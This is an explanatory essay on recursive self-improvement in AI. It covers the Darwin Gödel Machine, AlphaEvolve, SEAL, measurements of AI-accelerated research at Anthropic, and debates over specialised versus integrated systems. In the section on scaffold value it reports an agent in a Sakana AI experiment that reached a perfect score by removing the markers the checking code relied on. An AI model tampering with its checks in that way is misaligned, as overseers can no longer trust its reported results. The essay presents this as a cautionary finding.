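A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One does the machine's job and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, a proof searcher, generates possible rewrites of the machine's software and looks for a mathematical proof that one of them is worth making.

The designer has to define "worth making" exactly. One option is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

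*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each moment, and E is the expected value given the machine's information about its surroundings. The measure also accounts for the resources used for computing, including the search for proofs. Before any rewrite, the searcher must prove that rewriting the software now gives a higher *u* than leaving it alone.

Before Schmidhuber's machine rewrites its software, it must prove that the rewrite is better than waiting, because if it waits, it will keep searching and might find a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available to it, relative to its measure of success, axioms and resources. Once it has the proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

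The searcher reasons from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the initial software is, what resources each action uses and how the environment may react. Under one sample axiom, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input arrives. A Gödel machine's code is monolithic in that the software can rewrite any part of itself, but the machine isn't self-sufficient, because its hardware and rewards come from outside.

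Nobody has built a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, at a useful scale. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements however much computing power it has. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, because he thought humans could do little with an unprovable improvement either. That reply is weak from an engineering point of view, because people regularly adopt improvements without proof after trying them out.

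The practical obstacle is bigger, because a real machine can use only the improvements it can prove within its limits of time and memory, and current AI systems provide hardly any basis for such proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding tools to a coding agent. More tools should help, but the effect depends on how the model was trained, and a testing tool tuned for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. No one has axioms that predict how a large neural network will respond to such changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine was elusive until the arrival of agents built on language models, which test whether a change helps instead of proving it.

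Testing makes self-modification possible, but it also means that somebody has to choose the tests and decide which parts the system may touch.

### Agents that edit their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that edits the scaffold of a coding agent. Zhang and colleagues started it with one deliberately simple agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had a tool for running commands and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The researchers then ran the following loop 80 times.

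1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks with known tests.
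5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The rule for picking parents gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + children)

An agent's score is the fraction of tasks it solves, and only children that can still edit code count. Among childless agents, one that solves half the tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has had nine working children, it has almost no advantage over the weaker one if that agent is still childless. Strong agents therefore get most of the early attempts, but every agent that falls short of a perfect score keeps some chance of being chosen.

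Testing happened in stages to save money. Each child tried ten tasks, then fifty more if it passed the basic check, and only the best went on to a set of 200. The run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, and cost around $22,000 in model fees.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The agents had given themselves an editor that could show selected lines and replace selected text. They had also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. These changes would not surprise a human developer of coding agents.

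Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature of the loop removed, using the smaller task sets.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

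The version most relevant to recursive self-improvement has the original agent make every modification, so the agent doing the modifying never improves. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Letting better agents make the modifications added the other 10 or 11 points, so recursion helped, but less than ordinary repeated improvement did. The comparison is not quite even, because the full system's SWE-bench run cost about twice as much. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, at least on Polyglot, where three full runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

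The archive mattered even more. Without it, one bad edit spoiled everything that came after, much as one phone call could make Simon's watchmaker Tempus lose a whole unfinished watch. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that did worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its agents' code, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for picking parents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) formalizes this distinction by separating a system's changeable state from the outside resources it draws on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents' code is state, while calls to the model and feedback from the tests are resources. If the resources stay the same, a single unchanging program with access to them could simulate the entire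 run, including the edits. Self-editing therefore can't extend what the system could compute in principle. A system can still become much faster and more reliable within this limit, but the limit shows how much of the system's power depends on the parts it can't change.

### What a better scaffold is worth

Zhang and colleagues tested how far the improvements depended on the model by putting other models into the finished scaffold. The results only partly support their conclusion that the improvements generalise. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, no better than with the older model, while the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The newer model added almost nothing without a scaffold that used it well. On Polyglot, however, a scaffold that had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the original by little more than one percentage point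 when both were run with either of two Claude models instead. Scaffolds and models are easy to swap, but the gain from swapping one depends on the other.

A test can also give a wrong result if the system can tamper with it. Sakana AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, described a separate experiment in which agents were supposed to stop making up results from tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' checking code relied on. In the coding experiments, the diagnosing model could see the hidden tests, which might have let it pass on answers. The researchers read logs and code changes and found no sign that it had.

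SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026 OpenAI, which published the benchmark, reported that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed that September. These flaws affect comparisons between models more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's before-and-after comparison, because there the same model attempted the same tasks with two scaffolds, and anything it remembered could help it both times.

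Reported scores for later systems are much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one at 56.7 per cent and another at 78.3 per cent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. These systems used different models from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so nobody can attribute the difference to better self-modification methods alone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits the Huxley-Gödel Machine with finding that this is not always true. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do rather than by its own score. This is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, but it takes longer to measure because the descendants have to be created first.

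The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one agent's attempt at one task, while *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents before deciding what to change. A scaffold it evolved with one model scored 96.9 per cent on Polyglot when run with another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which shortens the cycle by building new tools for itself while it works on a task.

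Some of these systems can also edit parts that were fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 system called Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure it uses to make modifications. Dream-RSI improves the exploration strategy and leaves the coding agent unchanged, which is the reverse of what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. So researchers are making the self-improvement loop editable one part at a time, and each system still has some fixed part that evaluates the rest.

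A result from September 2026 gives an idea of how much the scaffold, the software outside a model's weights, can affect the performance of the strongest models. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of interactive puzzles with unexplained rules, all of which humans can solve. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested it with two scaffolds (often called harnesses in testing). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

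A good scaffold may not do the same for every model. When the benchmark came out in March, the best score was about 0.5%, and most of the progress since then came with new models. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with those features, in which case part of the gap comes from the fit between scaffold and weights. But anyone who estimates a system's ability from its weights alone, or from a test with one scaffold, could be badly wrong about what it will do with another scaffold.

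### Algorithms and kernels

AI companies depend on a lot of code that isn't part of any agent. Schedulers assign jobs to machines, and kernels are small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a basic operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, a system that improves such code.

An engineer marks the lines that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program runs each edited version, and AlphaEvolve stores good versions to include in later prompts. The loop resembles that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but AlphaEvolve edits other programs, not its own scaffold.

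AlphaEvolve improved a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini by finding a better rule for cutting large multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. By Google's own figures, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Google also reported that optimising such a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' work, and that a new scheduling rule recovered 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing capacity.

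Kernels suit this treatment because their interface is strict. A new version has to give the same answers as the old one, and timing it shows whether it is faster. Each attempt therefore gets quick, reliable feedback, like the click of a dial on Simon's faulty safe.

This loop does affect model weights, but indirectly, because a Gemini model improved the process that trains its successors. One pass through the loop would shorten a three-month training run by only about a day, and the successor would be no more capable unless Google used the saved time for more training. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback loops take months. Such savings also diminish as kernels approach the limits of their chips.

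### Weights

Most of a model's ability comes from its weights, so a system that improves them directly could gain much more than one that edits its scaffold. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, a method in which a model produces its own training material.

In the main experiment, a model with seven billion weights read a short passage and wrote notes on it, such as a list of its implications. The researchers' software trained the model on those notes by adjusting a small set of added weights. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. If a set of notes led to better answers, the software also trained the model to write more notes like them.

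Before this training, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised that only to 33.5 per cent, and training on the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model reached 47.0 per cent, slightly more than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, a small model chose some of its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent, but the researchers had selected a handful of puzzles they knew were solvable.

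SEAL meets one condition for recursive self-improvement, since the model gets better at producing the material that improves it. People still chose the network's design, the training method, the passages and the test questions. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, which is quick for a change to weights but very slow for an agent considering thousands of changes.

SEAL also showed catastrophic forgetting, a problem that affects most attempts to change weights a little at a time. As the model trained on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. A network doesn't reserve separate weights for each passage, so training on new passages overwrites some of what it learned from the old ones.

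Some methods make more targeted changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues identified a layer that seemed to matter for recalling facts. By changing the weights there, they could make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as a building in Rome. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether such edits carry over to related facts and found that they often do not. A single fact has consequences in many places, and the network has no index of them, so a model may place the tower in Rome and still give directions to it from Notre-Dame.

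An AI therefore can't improve one skill in its own weights the way the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its editor. It has to train on examples of that skill, and usually on enough examples of everything else to keep its other skills intact. When there are enough skills to preserve, it may make more sense to train a new model.

### The laboratory as the loop

When a company trains a successor, it can change almost everything at once: the data, the network's design, the training software and all of the weights. No agent has to rewrite itself for this to happen, as the engineer Eric Drexler has long argued. Current models help staff write code and run experiments, the training pipeline produces new weights, and staff then use the new model for the same work. Most of the evidence that this loop is speeding up comes from the companies themselves.

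In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced, and gave figures for, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* traces to Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

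By this measure Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledged two weaknesses: no standard method exists for such measurements, and using AI to evaluate AI work is risky. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure speed. If that 26 per cent had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old pace, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come mainly from the work that people and AI do together.

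OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month, announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined success and did the measuring itself. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

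The results of an outside test were less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

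Two papers are a small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since. The split between engineering and judgement still seems informative, because it matches what the companies report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. An AI researcher working without people would also constantly have to decide whether new results are worth publishing, and there is no clear test for that as there is for reproducing a result.

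The most detailed outside evidence so far appeared in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

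METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. People still directed the work and used the models mostly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's remark that there were "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

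In informal polls, staff gave a far higher estimate of their own productivity, about 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of a staff survey, objecting to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. But a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true if AI made about half of the work twelve times faster and left the other half unchanged. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one such slow step, human code review, which delays everything else as Claude writes more of the code.

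Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, though by an amount that is hard to state.

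METR had its own doubts about the estimate. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve fastest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Acceleration could also be underestimated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

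Anthropic's estimates had also been rising. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the same report put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and that the report on Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models, so the rise across the three estimates partly reflects how much each evaluator could see.

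A doubling matters to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models". In a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, but they show that the company based its decision more on a forecast than on a measurement.

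Even a confirmed doubling would not be an intelligence explosion, because the pace would also have to keep rising from one successor to the next. METR saw AI's contribution growing. It also found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, or one new model every month or two. These dates hint at the generation time, but they don't mark complete cycles of self-improvement, because one training run can begin before the previous model has contributed anything to it.

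The table compares the main example at each layer.

| Layer | What changes | What stays fixed | Who or what tests it | Length of a cycle | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold (Darwin Gödel Machine) | The agent's own code | Weights, benchmark, rule for picking parents | Automatic coding tests | About four hours per new agent | From 20% to 50% on a set of SWE-bench tasks |
| Algorithms and kernels (AlphaEvolve) | Lines of code that an engineer has marked | Gemini's weights, the scoring program | The scoring program, with engineers deciding what to use | Days for a kernel, months before a new model benefits | 1% less training time for Gemini |
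| Weights (SEAL) | A small set of added weights, and the skill of writing notes | Network design, training method, test questions | Questions about each passage | 30 to 45 seconds per trial | From 32.7% to 47.0% of questions correct |
| Whole successor (Anthropic) | All the weights, the data and the training methods | Human control over priorities, and the available chips in the short run | Benchmarks, staff and some outside evaluators | A finished training run every month or two | Progress about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |

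## Whether many specialised systems can do the work of one general system

At the AI companies, models, staff and a training pipeline each do part of the work of producing the next model, and no program does all of it. Before language models could do much engineering, Drexler (2019) thought that a division of labour like this could lead all the way to superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he called his account comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In this account, general ability comes from a large pool of services that includes the service of building new ones.

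### Research as a set of separate tasks

Drexler argued that AI research and development consists of loosely coupled tasks, none of which needs a system that can do everything. Researchers design training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for better network architectures and design chips. Other people turn the results into products by consulting customers, making prototypes, testing and monitoring. If AI can automate any given set of human tasks, it can automate these too, until it does all of AI research. AI systems would then produce better AI systems without any program having modified itself.

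A self-transforming agent is therefore not a natural part of the process. An advanced research system could build one, but the agent would be a product of the system, not part of it. Drexler also argued that putting the whole research process inside an agent would make the job harder. It would not simplify the system's contents, and the builders would have to add tight integration, independence and the ability to act in the world. He saw no gain in performance that would justify the effort.

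A takeoff could still be fast if many specialised systems did the work. Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace of such development. He thought people had become complacent because they wrongly believed the process needed a self-improving agent and were waiting for one to be invented.

If research divides into separate tasks, a unified agent is unnecessary, but it might still be better. Drexler argued that it would be worse because of the work needed to integrate its parts. In 2019, translation, speech recognition and game playing mostly had their own networks, and combining them looked like a large engineering project. How loosely the tasks are coupled also depends on the timescale. A chip designer and a designer of training algorithms can ignore each other for months, but over several years each has to respond to the other's work, much as the rooms in Simon's building slowly come to the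 same temperature.

### Learning and competence

Drexler thought that discussions of superintelligence had confused two meanings of "intelligence". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for doing difficult things well. If an illness stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve difficult problems, and people would still call her intelligent.

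The human brain both learns and does the work. AI developers routinely separate the two. One system learns, often from the pooled records of many running copies, and the developers release a fixed version of it to do the work. A fleet of self-driving cars can improve in this way. The cars send records of their journeys to the developer, which trains a new version, and every car downloads it. No car modifies itself, and a car that has a near miss learns no more from it than the rest of the fleet.

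By the same reasoning, a system could be extremely good at AI research without being able to change itself. It would produce improvements to other systems instead. This separation also helps with testing, because a fixed version behaves much the same from one day to the next.

Language models have blurred this distinction. Their weights usually stay fixed in use, but a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and an agent that keeps notes may change its behaviour over time. Drexler's distinction holds better for the weights than for the behaviour of the whole agent.

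### The case for an integrated system

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued against a related idea in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI calculates or advises and leaves the decisions to people. Gwern expected agents to beat tools commercially, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose what to compute and which data to learn from.

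Drexler's model can accommodate much of Gwern's argument. It allows agents as long as each has a bounded task, and choosing which data to collect can be such a task. The argument is a stronger objection to versions of the model in which a person approves every step, since a competitor could gain speed by removing the person.

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the more basic difficulty that many complex tasks don't divide into separable parts. Someone deciding whether a company should enter a new market, for example, has to weigh the product, the finances, the rivals and the staff against each other. Specialists can report on each of these, but each specialist will leave out details without knowing that they matter to the others.

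Drexler answered that structured organisations already do work beyond any individual. No one person understands every part of an airliner, but manufacturers can build one by dividing the design among teams. Drexler expected complex AI services to have a similar layered structure, "neither atomized nor monolithic".

But, as Yudkowsky pointed out, people work in teams because nobody can build one big human. An AI that could consider the whole design at once might do better without dividing the work. The dispute depends on whether specialised systems lose more by sharing only summaries of their work than they gain by specialising, and experiments can test that.

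### What large language models changed

Drexler returned to his model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He judged that its abstract picture of AI development fitted reality well, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and a single language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument about the drawbacks of integration, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also thought general agents had become easier to build than he had expected, and that developers would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

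The systems of 2026 fit some of his claims much better than others.

| Drexler's claim in 2019 | How it fits the systems of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can speed up AI research without an agent that transforms itself. | Well. Models help to write code and run experiments, and a separate pipeline trains the successor. |
| Learning can happen apart from use and draw on pooled experience. | Well for weights, less well for agents that keep notes or edit their own scaffold. |
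| Different services will run on substantially distinct systems. | Poorly. The same weights serve many purposes, and instructions and tools set the role. |
| Putting research ability inside general agents brings no advantage. | Partly. Companies run general agents by the thousand, but mostly on bounded tasks under supervision. |

AI development is organised much as Drexler described, but its parts are far more general than he expected. Generality has even made specialisation cheaper, because a developer can train one model at great expense and then use a page of instructions to adapt it to a particular role. Services that look separate to users may therefore share one set of weights and any faults in them.

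### General ability from a network of agents

In December 2025, a group at Google DeepMind took up the idea again in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. In what they call a patchwork AGI, a network of agents with different skills and tools has this ability, though no single agent does. The agents pass each task to whichever of them suits it best. Drexler mainly had deliberate development in mind, but a patchwork AGI could form without anyone planning it, from agents that different companies had built for their own customers.

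The case for expecting many specialised systems is economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers, programs that select where to send each request. Tomašev and colleagues add that even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less.

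Suppose that a frontier model costs $1 per task, and that a small model costs 5 cents and can handle four tasks in five. A business that routes each task correctly pays an average of 24 cents and saves about three-quarters of its bill, but it still sends one task in five to the frontier model. These savings explain why small models would exist alongside a large one, but they don't show that small models could together replace the large one on the tasks that only it can do.

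Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that a group of agents can produce together but none could produce alone. Agent A manages the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. One capable model with the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code might write the report by itself. The paper's argument also rested on the uneven abilities of individual models. When it appeared, most of them could not complete software tasks that took a skilled person three hours. METR has since measured one model at 16 hours or more. The gaps that a patchwork would fill are therefore shrinking, although the difference in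 price remains.

How soon a patchwork might form depends on how easily agents can work together. If every connection needs custom engineering, the network will stay sparse. Common standards make it denser. For example, the Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could build up gradually or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, an agent that divides up and assigns work. It might even emerge with no central orchestrator. People could also supply missing skills. The network would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

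There might be no clear moment when such a system comes into existence. A laboratory can test a single model, but nobody owns the whole network or has an obvious reason to test it. The paper suggests watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

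The first of these signs is easy to misread. A model that can't do long multiplication and a calculator that can't process text will together show this sign on any word problem with large enough numbers. A fairer comparison would give the best single member the group's tools and computing budget.

### Intelligence as a social process

Tomašev and colleagues treat the patchwork as one plausible route to AGI. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They say the vision of a "single, titanic mind" is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of humans interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city.

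As part of their evidence, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

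But Yudkowsky's point about teams also applies to this history, since no society could build a larger brain, whereas AI developers can build larger networks and have done so repeatedly. A few transitions in human and primate history are also weak evidence for "almost certainly".

The future Evans and colleagues describe has considerable unity. In one of their examples, an agent facing a hard problem copies itself, gives each copy a subtask and combines the results. The copies could all run on one set of weights, belong to one company and serve one goal, which would make them a single system in nearly every respect that matters for its aims, even if they ran in different places.

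### Debate inside one model

Their other evidence comes from experiments on individual models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports these experiments, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. The experiments used reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

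The researchers collected the written reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. They used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find signs of conversation in it, such as questions with answers, changes of perspective and disagreements. They also compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but lacks the reasoning training. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found that R1's was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The researchers call this pattern a society of thought.

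They then tested whether the pattern helps to cause correct answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many simpler features, they found a feature that was active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this feature in a small version of R1, its accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent when they pushed the feature in the opposite direction.

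In a third experiment, they trained a model with three billion weights on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the correct format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and its reasoning included more self-questioning and self-disagreement, although the training directly rewarded neither. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group was at about 38 per cent and the monologue group at 28. In a second family of small models, the gap widened, with the dialogue group at 40 per cent and the monologue group at 18 after 150 steps.

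This is good evidence that arguing with itself helps a model to reason, at least for small models on simple tasks. The evidence that several minds take part is weaker. Strengthening the surprise feature also led the model to check its results nearly six more times per problem, which a person working alone can also do. The researchers showed that Gemini could estimate the number of speakers in unlabelled transcripts of human debates, but every debate had at least two speakers, so we don't know how many it would find in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

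Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion. The distinction matters little to whether a self-improving AI must be a single system. The model has one set of weights, and a single copy can produce the whole debate as one text to reach one answer. An operator can end the whole debate by stopping that copy.

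The result may even favour integrated systems. If a model can act as its own critic, the critic has access to all the working so far, and nobody has to summarise the problem for a second agent. Evans and colleagues are right that good reasoning can have a social structure, but this doesn't show that the structure needs more than one system.

### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) is the most extensive controlled comparison of teams and single agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It kept the instructions and tools the same and gave teams and single agents matching computing budgets, so that teams would not win merely by doing more work.

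The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them against each other. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, members debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets members talk directly to each other.

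The table gives the single agent's success rate for each type of task, and how much the best and worst teams' rates differed from it in relative terms.

| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
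| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3 per cent, but individual results differed greatly. The financial tasks resemble DeepMind's example of the report. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, all without waiting for one another. The orchestrator combined their findings.

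The same approach hurt performance in the planning game. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Each step in this game depends on the one before, so the team gained nothing from working in parallel and used up its budget on messages.

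Communication generally added many turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 670 per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. Extrapolating from small teams, Kim, Gu and colleagues predict about 157 turns for a team of ten.

The gain in finance also did not need specialised models. Each standard team used one model and gave its members different roles, so organisation must have produced the improvement. A smaller trial on web research mixed stronger and weaker models. Mixed centralised teams did worse than teams made only of the strong model, by 12.6 percentage points on average, and mixed decentralised teams gained only 2 points. This is weak support for a patchwork, though the trial used general models of different strengths, not true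 specialists. Strong workers also mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which is some reason to doubt that a better orchestrator could suddenly turn a network of limited agents into an AGI.

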